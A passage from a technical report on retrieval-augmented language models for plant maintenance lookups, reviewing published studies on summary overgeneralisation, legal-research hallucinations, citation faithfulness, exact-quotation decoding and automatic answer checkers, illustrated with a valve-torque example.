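The evidence on dropped conditions comes from science and medicine, not engineering. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without giving any quantity, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

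One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions, and how many of their summaries did. The last column gives the results for a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

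| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Across the abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. A plant should not assume that an instruction to be accurate will keep the conditions in a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, worked better. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

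People also exaggerate when they summarise, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with specialists who had summarised 100 medical articles for a journal service. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the specialists' summaries.

These percentages do not carry over directly to maintenance. Procedures are already written as present-tense instructions, so two of the three signs would mean little there. Losing a limiting phrase matters much more. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the most common change in the older models was from a specific group to a whole category, though they give this breakdown only for those models.

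A system that summarises records of past events, as NIVA's Operating Experience Assistant does, can introduce unwarranted recommendations. Suppose a record states that one plant tightened a leaking cover to 90 newton metres and the leak stopped. If the summary reads "Tighten a leaking cover to 90 newton metres", it presents that one repair as advice for every plant.

The models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better or worse. Most of the newer models in the study generalised more than the older ones, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

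### Errors in legal research tools

Lawyers also work with superseded documents, because courts overrule earlier decisions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial RAG tools for legal research. The vendors had advertised that their methods avoided hallucinations (false output from a language model).

Magesh and colleagues registered their 202 questions with an outside organisation before the evaluation, so they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 concerned law that varies by place or changes over time, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. In a sample of 48, another grader who had not seen the first grades agreed with 85% of them.

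An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition includes contradictions and outdated law as well as invented material. An answer counted as incomplete if the system refused the question or gave no source for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
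| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but less than the vendors had advertised.

Several of the errors resemble those in the valve example. Ask Practical Law AI said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the area covered by one US appeals court. The article it cited described the ban but went on to say that this same court had struck it down, which the tool left out. Lexis+ AI presented an old rule about vehicle searches as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it, which is like giving the old torque with a link to revision 8.

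Better retrieval would have prevented only some of these errors. Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to each failure. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers could not see which passages had reached the model.

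Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer usually contains more statements, any of which can be wrong. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 has a 33% chance. A mechanic who needs one torque value is safer with a one-sentence answer, provided it includes the conditions under which that value applies.

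Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and did not try to match the mix that lawyers usually ask. Their rates are also out of date because the products have changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or West's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

The evaluation company Vals AI ran a later test in July 2025 that also left these products out. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis did not take part. Of 210 questions, three smaller legal tools answered 79 to 81% correctly and ChatGPT answered 80% correctly. The tests used different questions and grading, so the higher figures do not prove that legal tools had improved since 2024.

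Vals AI also tested lawyers who did the research by hand. They were right 71% of the time according to LawNext, or 69% according to LLRX. An error rate of one in five is therefore not enough reason by itself to return to manual research, at least in law. LLRX also describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks. Those who used a RAG tool produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, and worked much faster.

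### Well supported and still wrong

The closest test for nuclear documents is a benchmark on the safety analysis report for a small reactor from the US company NuScale. The report describes the design and explains how it meets the regulator's requirements. In *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues wrote 200 questions about two of the report's chapters, 512 pages in total. The questions asked for facts, comparisons, or judgements about whether the design met a requirement. Three in eight needed evidence from both chapters.

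Their system is an agent that starts from the table of contents, then opens sections and runs keyword searches for up to four rounds. It stores what it finds in a knowledge graph, which it uses to choose the next step. An optional part labels the links between pieces of evidence, for instance to mark that a design "satisfies" a rule. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and three language models graded them by majority vote.

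The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 81.5% and a support score of 0.93 together, but these figures come from different versions of the system. The version without the labelled links had an accuracy of 81.5% and a support score of 0.90, while the version with them had 81.0% and 0.93.

The support score, which the paper calls faithfulness, is the share of an answer's statements that follow from the retrieved text. "Fit the new gasket and tighten the bolts to 85 newton metres" contains two statements. If both revisions were retrieved, both statements are supported, so the answer scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1 even though it is wrong. "Tighten the bolts to 70 newton metres" also scores 1, although it omits the gasket. The score does not depend on whether a passage is current or on what the answer leaves out.

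Jeon and colleagues tested five other retrieval methods on the same questions, with the same model writing the answers.

| Method | How it finds evidence | Accuracy | Accuracy on factual questions | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, no labelled links | Chooses each step from all the evidence so far | 81.5% | 72.9% | 0.90 |
| RAPTOR | Searches passages and layered summaries of them | 75.5% | 62.9% | 0.74 |
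| LightRAG | Searches a knowledge graph and passages | 73.0% | 61.4% | 0.89 |
| HippoRAG | Ranks passages through links in a knowledge graph | 70.5% | 62.9% | 0.76 |
| GraphRAG | Searches a knowledge graph and summaries of its clusters | 49.5% | 38.6% | 0.28 |
| PageIndex | Uses the agent's tools but ignores earlier evidence when choosing a step | 43.5% | 25.7% | 0.58 |

A better support score did not always mean more correct answers. LightRAG scored far higher than RAPTOR on support but answered five fewer questions correctly.

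GraphRAG did badly because its summaries lost details. On factual questions, the text it retrieved contained only 11% of the needed evidence, and Jeon and colleagues found that numbers had disappeared when the software summarised the clusters. If a plant stores summaries of its procedures for search, a torque value could already be missing when someone searches for it.

The 38-point gap between the agent and PageIndex is the best evidence so far that an agent should plan from what it has already found. However, the agent's lead over RAPTOR was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the agent took 48 seconds to answer, while RAPTOR took about 2 seconds.

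The overall accuracy probably overstates how well the system performs. The right answer to 98% of the judgement questions was yes, because a safety analysis report describes a design that is meant to comply. A program that always answered yes would have given the right verdict more often than the agent, which got 92.3% of these questions right. On the other 135 questions, the agent's accuracy was 76%. It was least accurate on factual questions, the type closest to the mechanic's question.

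Jeon and colleagues argue that the system is safer than its accuracy suggests. The version with labelled links got 38 of 200 questions wrong, but 29 of those answers were well supported, and the retrieved text contained most of the evidence. They mainly attribute these errors to strict grading. In their example, the system gave the pressuriser's volume as 578 cubic feet, which matched the reference answer, but it was marked wrong because it also gave the volume of one section. Excluding the 29 answers leaves 9 failures, or 4.5%.

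That figure is too optimistic as an estimate of dangerous errors. Jeon and colleagues sorted the failures by their scores for support and retrieval, and an answer that merged revisions or dropped a condition would score well on both. The paper calls the group "Expression / reasoning", so it may include errors of reasoning too. The real failure rate is between 4.5% and 19%, and an engineer would have to read the 29 answers to find it.

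Conversely, the graders accepted 38 answers, nearly a quarter of all the correct ones, for which the system had not retrieved enough evidence. The model had presumably filled the gaps from its training. This may work for questions about a published reactor design, but training is not a reliable source for one plant's current torque values.

The labelled links also show that a system can easily lose an exception. Two of the three links labelled "violates" concerned systems that the safety report deliberately leaves outside the strictest earthquake category because their failure would not affect safety equipment. The requirement did not apply to them, so they could not violate it. Jeon and colleagues consider these labels useful because they lead a reviewer to the right place. The labels do help if the reviewer reads the section, but a summary that repeated them would be wrong.

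### Questions with no answer in the documents

Suppose the mechanic asks when to retighten the bolts and the procedure gives no interval. A good system would reply that it found none. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes RIKER, a test for this that generates documents from a list of known facts, so the testers know what the documents do and do not contain. In one experiment, half of the 300 questions were about facts in the documents and half were about facts that did not exist.

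Models that were good at finding facts did not always report when a fact was missing. GLM-4.5 correctly answered 96.7% of questions whose answers were present and invented answers to 2.1% of those whose answers were missing. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost as accurate on the first group, at 95.1%, but invented answers to 17.3% of the second. A plant that tests its system only on answerable questions would see little difference between the two models.

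*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) took the same approach with 35 models. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, somewhat more than Ontario Power Generation's first design sent to its language model, the best model invented 1.19% of answers. Other leading models invented 5 to 7%, and the median model about 25%. These rates are for each model's best temperature, which a plant would have to find by testing. With 128,000 tokens, models that had done well could lose 10 to 30 points of overall accuracy, and they invented more answers.

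These rates apply only to questions that the corpus cannot answer. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions at a plant are of this kind. A model that invents answers to 25% of them would produce 12 or 13 false answers, and one that does so for 6% would produce three. Adding missing procedures to the corpus would reduce the number of false answers without any change to the model.

The study covered open-weight models as of the end of 2025. An organisation can download these models and run them on its own computers, so the study is relevant to plants that cannot send documents to an outside supplier. It gives no rates for the closed models sold by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or for models released in 2026.

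### Engineering tools in use

The announcements of Neutron and NIVA give no error rate. Some of the same errors occurred at an Oak Ridge National Laboratory workshop in May 2025, where fourteen teams spent a day using ChatGPT, Claude and other models on nuclear research problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) lists wrong parameter values, incorrect citations and overly general responses among the problems, but does not give their frequency. The teams were planning research, which is a different task from looking up a plant procedure.

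In Ontario Power Generation's pilot, reviewers did not accept the source grounding of one response in five. This is the closest thing to an error rate from daily work, but it measures grounding, not correctness. If the figure comes from the pilot's 30 test questions, it represents about six responses.

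## Source citations and exact quotation

A citation lets the mechanic compare an answer with its source. How easily they can do this at the bench depends on how the software attached the citation and what opens when they click it.

### Three ways to attach a source

Many systems have the model write citations as it answers. The software puts an identifier before each passage and prompts the model to repeat the right identifier after each statement. The software can guarantee that each cited passage exists and was given to the model, because it can delete any identifier it did not supply. This check is not possible when a model cites web addresses from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13% of the addresses cited by commercial systems were fabricated.

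A real identifier can still be attached to the wrong statement. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined chat assistants that search the web. For a substantial fraction of claims, the evidence was in a source cited elsewhere in the same answer, and for others it was in search results the answer never cited. In the valve example, the mechanic might read "70 newton metres" with a link to a training handout that gives no torque, even though the generator also received revision 8.

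Other systems add citations afterwards. The model writes an answer without citations, and a second step searches for a passage that matches each statement. Because this step covers every statement, it can flag any for which it finds no support. However, it searches for passages that agree with what the model wrote. If the model wrote 85 newton metres, the second step will find revision 7 and cite it, wherever the model got the number. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of citing during and after writing, which found a consistent trade-off between citing more statements and citing them correctly.

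One variant is to choose the evidence before the model writes its answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tested this on hospital records as one of three prompting methods. The model received a fixed set of sentences from a patient's notes and wrote its answer from those. This narrows the possible sources of a statement, but the model can still misread a sentence or add something from its training.

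The strictest approach copies text from the document and shows it as a quotation. The software can then guarantee that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they answer the question or that the quotation continues far enough to include any conditions that apply.

### What the link should open

Suppose the valve procedure is 40 pages long. The citation can open the whole file, the page with the torque value, or that page with one sentence highlighted.

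| The link opens | Easy to check | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole procedure | The revision number on the cover | The torque, which the mechanic has to find |
| The right page | The torque and the steps around it | A warning on another page |
| One highlighted sentence | The torque | The next sentence, and the revision number if the viewer hides the page header |

A link to the whole document also makes a bad citation harder to detect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models on checking legal citations, some of them deliberately corrupted. The models caught nearly all the citations that named the wrong case. When a citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in legal briefs. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic. The study tested models, not people,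 but a mechanic who opens a long procedure for the right valve could make the same mistake. A highlighted sentence makes the mistake easier to avoid, because the mechanic can see at once whether the sentence contains the number 70.

To highlight a sentence, the software must record the exact position of each passage in the original file. Some suppliers already offer this, including Anthropic, whose Citations API returns the position of the cited text down to the character. For scanned records, the link should open the image of the page, because the recognised text would repeat any misread digit.

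A plant can combine the advantages of citation and exact quotation by displaying the original page with the quoted sentence highlighted and the revision number and status at the top of the screen. This display would still not have shown a technician the GIA 63 caution that Ha and colleagues describe, because the caution was three pages after the start of the installation instructions.

### Citation recall and precision

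Two measures summarise how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the assistant gives the mechanic this answer.

| Statement | Citation | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Release the pressure in the line. | Revision 8, page 11 | Yes |
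| Fit the new gasket. | Revision 8, page 12 | Yes |
| Tighten the bolts to 70 newton metres. | Revision 8, page 12 | Yes |
| | Design change notice | Yes |
| Tighten them in a star pattern. | Revision 8, page 12 | Yes |
| Retighten them after 24 hours. | Training handout | No |

Four of the answer's five statements are fully supported, so its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. Five of its six citations support their statements, so its precision is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

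Precision can improve without making the answer safer. If the system drops the citation to the training handout but keeps the invented step, precision rises to 5 ÷ 5 = 1 and recall stays at 0.80. A system can also raise precision by adding citations that are correct but useless. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The response had five citations, all attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none for the actual answer, "three months".

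Neither measure reflects the importance of a statement. An answer gets the same score whether its unsupported statement is the torque value or the star tightening pattern. A plant that tests its system should therefore report separate scores for numbers, limits and warnings.

### How current models score

Liu, Zhang and Liang evaluated the citations of AI search engines in 2023, but the systems they tested are long out of date. SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* discusses this test and points out that working links did not ensure support, even when the model had retrieved documents.

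In 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models by having them search the web and write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. Software then fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. The measure of factual support is close to citation precision.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
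|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

The linked page is usually on the right subject, so a citation looks better than it is to a reader who only glances at the page. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 below Opus 4.5, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

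The scoring was strict. A fact counted as unsupported if the judging model was unsure about it, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if it was intended only for the last one. The gap between the scores for being on topic and for supporting the facts is more informative than the absolute figures, because both columns come from the same citations and the same kind of judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* quotes another test, in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. A supplier that advertises "citation accuracy" should therefore have to state how it counts.

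Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confused facts from different sources as the text accumulated. This is a reason for caution about agents that run dozens of searches. A lookup like the mechanic's should need only a few, but even with a limit of two, about one fact in five lacked support.

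A citation can also support only part of a statement. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had two language models judge 4,649 citations, most of them written by DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, to real biomedical papers. One judge found that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% did not support it. The other judge found that 11% did not support it. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may support some claims better than the judges found. A maintenance answer that dropped "for the new gasket only" could count as partly supported, and a yes-or-no score would not show that the support was only partial.

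Later models still overrate sources that barely mention a topic. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, to three tools, two of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All three tools identified the 18 articles that discussed the pattern in any depth, but they also put 40 to 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing in that group. In a plant, such a tool might treat a handout that mentions a valve once as a source on how to maintain it. The tools did better at summarizing the literature. Two weather experts, who did not know which tool had written which summary, found the summaries largely accurate.

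None of these tests used a plant's own procedures. A closed corpus avoids broken links and invented URLs, and answering a short factual question is easier than writing a research report. But the main failure in these tests was citing a relevant source that does not support the statement, and that can happen in any corpus.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

Citation recall and precision compare an answer with its sources, but they do not show how the model arrived at the answer. Suppose the model learned in training that valves of this size usually need 70 newton metres. It could answer from memory, then find the same number in revision 8 and cite it correctly without having relied on the procedure.

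Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the document is among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. Ordinary citation tests check only the second condition. Citations added in a separate step after the answer is finished fail the third, because they had no part in producing the text.

To test a model that writes its own citations, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained for RAG. The questions came from a set of 1,444 that real users had asked and that Wikipedia can answer. The experiment had four steps:

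1. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, with no sentence around it.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

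A model that had used the original source should have ignored the stray phrase. The result depended heavily on which document the researchers had altered.

| Altered document | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often arrives at an answer first and then looks for a document that contains the same words.

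The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of the three results and comes from documents altered to prompt such citations, so it is not the rate for the model's ordinary citations. Wallat and colleagues also assume that adding a phrase to one document does not change how the model reaches its answer, which they acknowledge they did not verify. They tested a single model from 2024, in a compressed version that fits on one processor. The experiment is good evidence that models can cite by matching words, but it does not show how often current models do.

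Faithfulness matters more when the reader treats a citation as proof without opening it. A mechanic who opens revision 8 and finds that the procedure gives 70 newton metres for the gasket on the bench can use that figure wherever the model got it. Someone who doesn't check assumes that the model took the number from the procedure and would have given a different number if the procedure had been different. If the model answered from memory, it may still give 70 after revision 9 changes the torque to 65, and cite an old handout that contains the same number.

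An unfaithful citation can also mislead an engineer investigating a wrong answer. The engineer may correct the cited document and find that the system repeats the error.

A plant can test whether an answer came from the page it cites. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the document should change either the answer or the evidence the model uses for it. They did not run this test, but an engineer can easily do so by changing 70 to 71 in an isolated test copy and asking the question again. If the system still answers 70 and cites the altered page, the number did not come from that page.

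### Copying the text word for word

A language model normally generates a quotation one token at a time, like the rest of its answer, so it can change a word or a digit even inside quotation marks. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that prevents this. The team, from the University of Toulouse and Airbus Protect, has aircraft maintenance in mind, where staff must follow the approved manual exactly.

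At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely to come next. The new method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), leaves these scores alone until the model produces an opening square bracket, which marks the start of a quotation. From then on, the software replaces the score of each token v as follows:

- new score(v) = old score(v), if v continues a run of text found in a retrieved passage, or if v closes the bracket
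- new score(v) = −∞, for every other token

A score of minus infinity gives the token a probability of zero. After the model closes the bracket, it can write freely again and open another quotation later in the same answer.

In the valve example, suppose "70" occurs only once in the passages. After the model has opened a bracket and copied "70", it can only continue with "newton" or close the bracket. It cannot write "76 newton metres" inside the brackets, because no passage contains those words. But it can close the bracket after "70" and write "foot-pounds" outside it. The guarantee covers only the text inside the brackets, and the model controls when they open and close.

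Signé and colleagues built a test set called SEMAeroSQuAD from 1,420 questions about aeronautics and space in SQuAD 2.0, a general reading-comprehension test. They kept each original answer as the quotation and had Google's Gemini 2.5 write a sentence around it. They had maintenance work in mind, but the test set contains no maintenance manuals, and one of its questions is about when the Space Race began. The results therefore show whether a system copies accurately from technical prose, but give little evidence of how well it would handle torque tables, cautions or competing revisions.

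The table compares CHyD with SEMQA, an earlier method that asks the model to put quotations in brackets but does not force it to copy. Each model received the right passage and four irrelevant ones. A quotation matches the expected answer only if it has exactly the same words.

| Model | Quotations that are word for word, SEMQA | Word for word, CHyD | Quotations that match the expected answer, SEMQA | Match, CHyD |
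|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 93.3% | 99.9% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 74.7% | 98.6% | 29.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 94.1% | 100.0% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

CHyD almost eliminated altered quotations. The few that remained seem to have occurred because the model sometimes produced the bracket and the first letter of the quotation as a single token, which did not trigger the copying mode. The benefit was largest for Mistral Nemo, which had altered a quarter of its quotations without CHyD. The same model did even worse with SEMQA on a set of medical questions, where only 37% of its quotations were word for word.

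CHyD did little to help the models choose the right words to copy. The match scores understate how well the models did, because "117 aircraft" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "117". On a looser measure of whether the quoted text contains the expected answer, CHyD scored 75 to 87%. Mistral Nemo scored 75% with CHyD, down from 81% with SEMQA.

CHyD also does not stop a model from answering when it should decline. A quarter of the questions had no answer in the passages, and the prompt included an instruction to reply "No answer" in that case. The published figures imply that the three models still answered between half and four fifths of these questions, so a mechanic could receive an exact quotation in reply to a question that the procedure does not address. Signé and colleagues describe the models as good at declining, with overall accuracy of 80 to 86% under CHyD, but a program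 that answered every question would have been right about 75% of the time.

With five passages, copying also raised the average response time from about 0.8 seconds to 4.3 seconds, which would hardly matter to someone who now spends minutes searching.

Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small, older model that writes no text but marks where an answer starts and ends in a passage. It answered in about a hundredth of a second and matched the expected answer 54% of the time, well above all three larger models. On two sets of medical questions, however, it matched only 1 to 2% of the time. A plant could try such a model for lookups where the answer is a single value in a sentence, and display the whole sentence.

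### A drone-regulation assistant

A plant can also control citations by how it prepares its documents. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) describe an assistant for people who apply for permission to fly drones or assess those applications. It searches only selected rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

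The team divided the core rules by hand so that each passage is one article or one piece of official guidance, with its title and page number. A citation therefore points to a complete legal unit. The software gives the model the best passages with their identifiers and instructs it to use only these and to state when the evidence is insufficient. The user sees the answer beside a panel of sources. The system also stores the passages, their order and the final list of sources, so that an assessor can reconstruct what the model was given.

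Tables are a weak point in this design because the assistant searches ChatGPT 5.2's written explanation of each table instead of the table itself. If a citation leads to one of these explanations, the user is checking one model's words against another's, and even an exact quotation would not come from the regulation. Citations therefore need the page number so that the user can find the original table.

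Immordino and colleagues tested the assistant with questions about five passages, each worded in three ways. They counted an answer as grounded only if its sources supported every sentence and its citations backed up the claims.

| Wording of the question | Right passage ranked first | Answer grounded | Answer used the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the regulation | 100% | 50% | 50% |
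| Synonyms | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Reworked | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The test was very small, and the paper reports 15 questions although the percentages fit 12, or four for each wording. It also does not explain what was wrong with half of the answers in the first row, which it does not count as grounded, unsupported or incomplete. If there were 12 questions, only five answers were grounded. Still, the first row shows that a system can find the right passage every time and fail to use or cite it properly. When the evidence was weak or spread over several passages, the assistant tended to leave out conditions, exceptions and limits.

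A second function takes a few details of a planned flight and returns four classifications, such as the likely route to approval, each with an explanation and sources. The researchers ran five example flights ten times each. On average, 92% of the repeated runs gave the same classification, and 82% of the classifications were correct. The likely route to approval was the weakest, with 83% agreement between runs and 67% accuracy. These accuracy figures also do not fit five flights, since each flight should count for 20 percentage points. If they are roughly right, the assistant sometimes repeated the same wrong classification, so asking the same question twice is a poor way to check an answer.

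Immordino and colleagues propose adding a check that matches each finished sentence to a passage and flags or removes sentences without support. This would combine citations written by the model with a search afterwards. It could catch an invented step in a procedure but would not catch a missing one.

### When an exact quotation misleads

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. An exact quotation answers the first and helps with the second. "Tighten the cover bolts to 85 newton metres" quotes revision 7 exactly but is inadequate for a valve with the new gasket. If both revisions are among the passages, CHyD allows the model to copy either number, so the plant has to use revision labels to exclude the old revision before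 the model starts to write.

A quotation can also be exact but stop too early. Suppose revision 8 reads, "Tighten the cover bolts to 70 newton metres. If the old gasket is still fitted, stop and contact engineering." If the system quotes only the first sentence, a mechanic with the old gasket won't be told to stop.

One example that Signé and colleagues present as a success has a similar flaw. The source passage describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration, in selecting air traffic controllers, replaced a preference for trained candidates with a personality test "open to anyone irrespective of experience". With CHyD, the answer was that anyone could now be a controller irrespective of experience. In the passage, "anyone" refers to who may take the test, but the answer leaves out the test.

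Short quotations are the most prone to this problem because the model writes everything around them. CHyD can also quote different passages in one answer, so it could still combine the new gasket from revision 8 with the old torque from revision 7 while quoting every word exactly.

A plant can reduce these risks by making the procedure step the smallest unit that the system may quote. The software would copy the whole numbered step, with any attached caution or note, and show the revision number and status beside it. It could also block answers that combine quotations from two revisions of the same procedure. These rules require documents that mark where each step begins and which cautions belong to it, and many scanned records lack those markings. Answers would also be longer, but the mechanic would read approved text with its conditions included.

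## Automatic checks and declining to answer

A citation protects the mechanic only if someone checks the answer against the cited source. Software can do part of this check before the mechanic sees the answer, and block the answer if the source does not support it. If the retrieved passages do not contain an answer, the software can also decline before the model writes anything.

### Checking one statement at a time

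Suppose the generator writes, "Fit the new gasket, tighten the bolts to 70 foot-pounds and retighten them after 24 hours," and cites revision 8. A typical checker works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into statements that each make one claim. This answer has three.
2. The software pairs each statement with the cited passage, or with all the retrieved passages.
3. A second model scores how well the text supports the statement, for instance from 0 to 1.
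4. If a score falls below a threshold, the software blocks the answer, deletes the statement or adds a warning.

The second model can be a general language model prompted to act as a judge, or an entailment model, which is a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on short biographies based on Wikipedia pages. An entailment model with 184 million parameters did as well as language models many times its size, or better. The paper reports that it used less than a hundredth of the computation. The paper's estimates for a single pass give about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, so the larger saving may include repeated scoring. A plant could run a checker of this size on its own computers.

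In step 2, a checker that compares "85 newton metres" only with the cited passage from revision 7 will pass it. A checker that rejects any statement contradicted by a retrieved passage will block "85" because revision 8 contradicts it. It will also block a correct "70" whenever revision 7 is among the retrieved passages, but the mechanic then at least has a reason to open the procedure.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) explains that some checkers give one verdict for the whole answer, while others mark the doubtful words. Marking the words shows a mechanic what to look up. Deleting them is risky because the deletion can remove a necessary condition. If the software removes the low-scoring phrase "only with the new gasket", the remaining instruction is worse than the original.

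To catch omissions, a plant could also check that the answer includes every condition and caution from the cited step. None of the studies described here tested this.

### Rules for numbers, tags and revisions

"70 foot-pounds" and "70 newton metres" look alike to a model that compares meanings, but simple rules can tell them apart.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each number must appear in the cited passage with the same unit | "70 foot-pounds" | "85 newton metres" with a citation to revision 7 |
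| Each equipment tag must match the question and the passage exactly | The torque for CV141 in reply to a question about CV114 | A question about "this valve" |
| Each cited document must be current in the document-control system | Any answer from revision 7 | A status that nobody has updated |
| Each quotation must match the passage word for word | "76 newton metres" in quotation marks | A quotation that stops before its condition |

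Only the third rule catches a torque value that revision 7 fully supports. The first rule will also block some correct answers, such as one that converts 70 newton metres to 52 foot-pounds. The plant could forbid the model to convert units and use ordinary software for that instead.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the software company FlowX, describes a checker that combines exact matching, approximate matching and arithmetic into one weighted score. Approximate matching is useful for names with several spellings, but it could confuse tags such as CV114 and CV141, which contain the same characters. In a weighted score, nine matching values can also outweigh one wrong torque. A plant should check numbers and tags with exact rules that an answer either passes or fails.

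### Fewer errors, fewer answers

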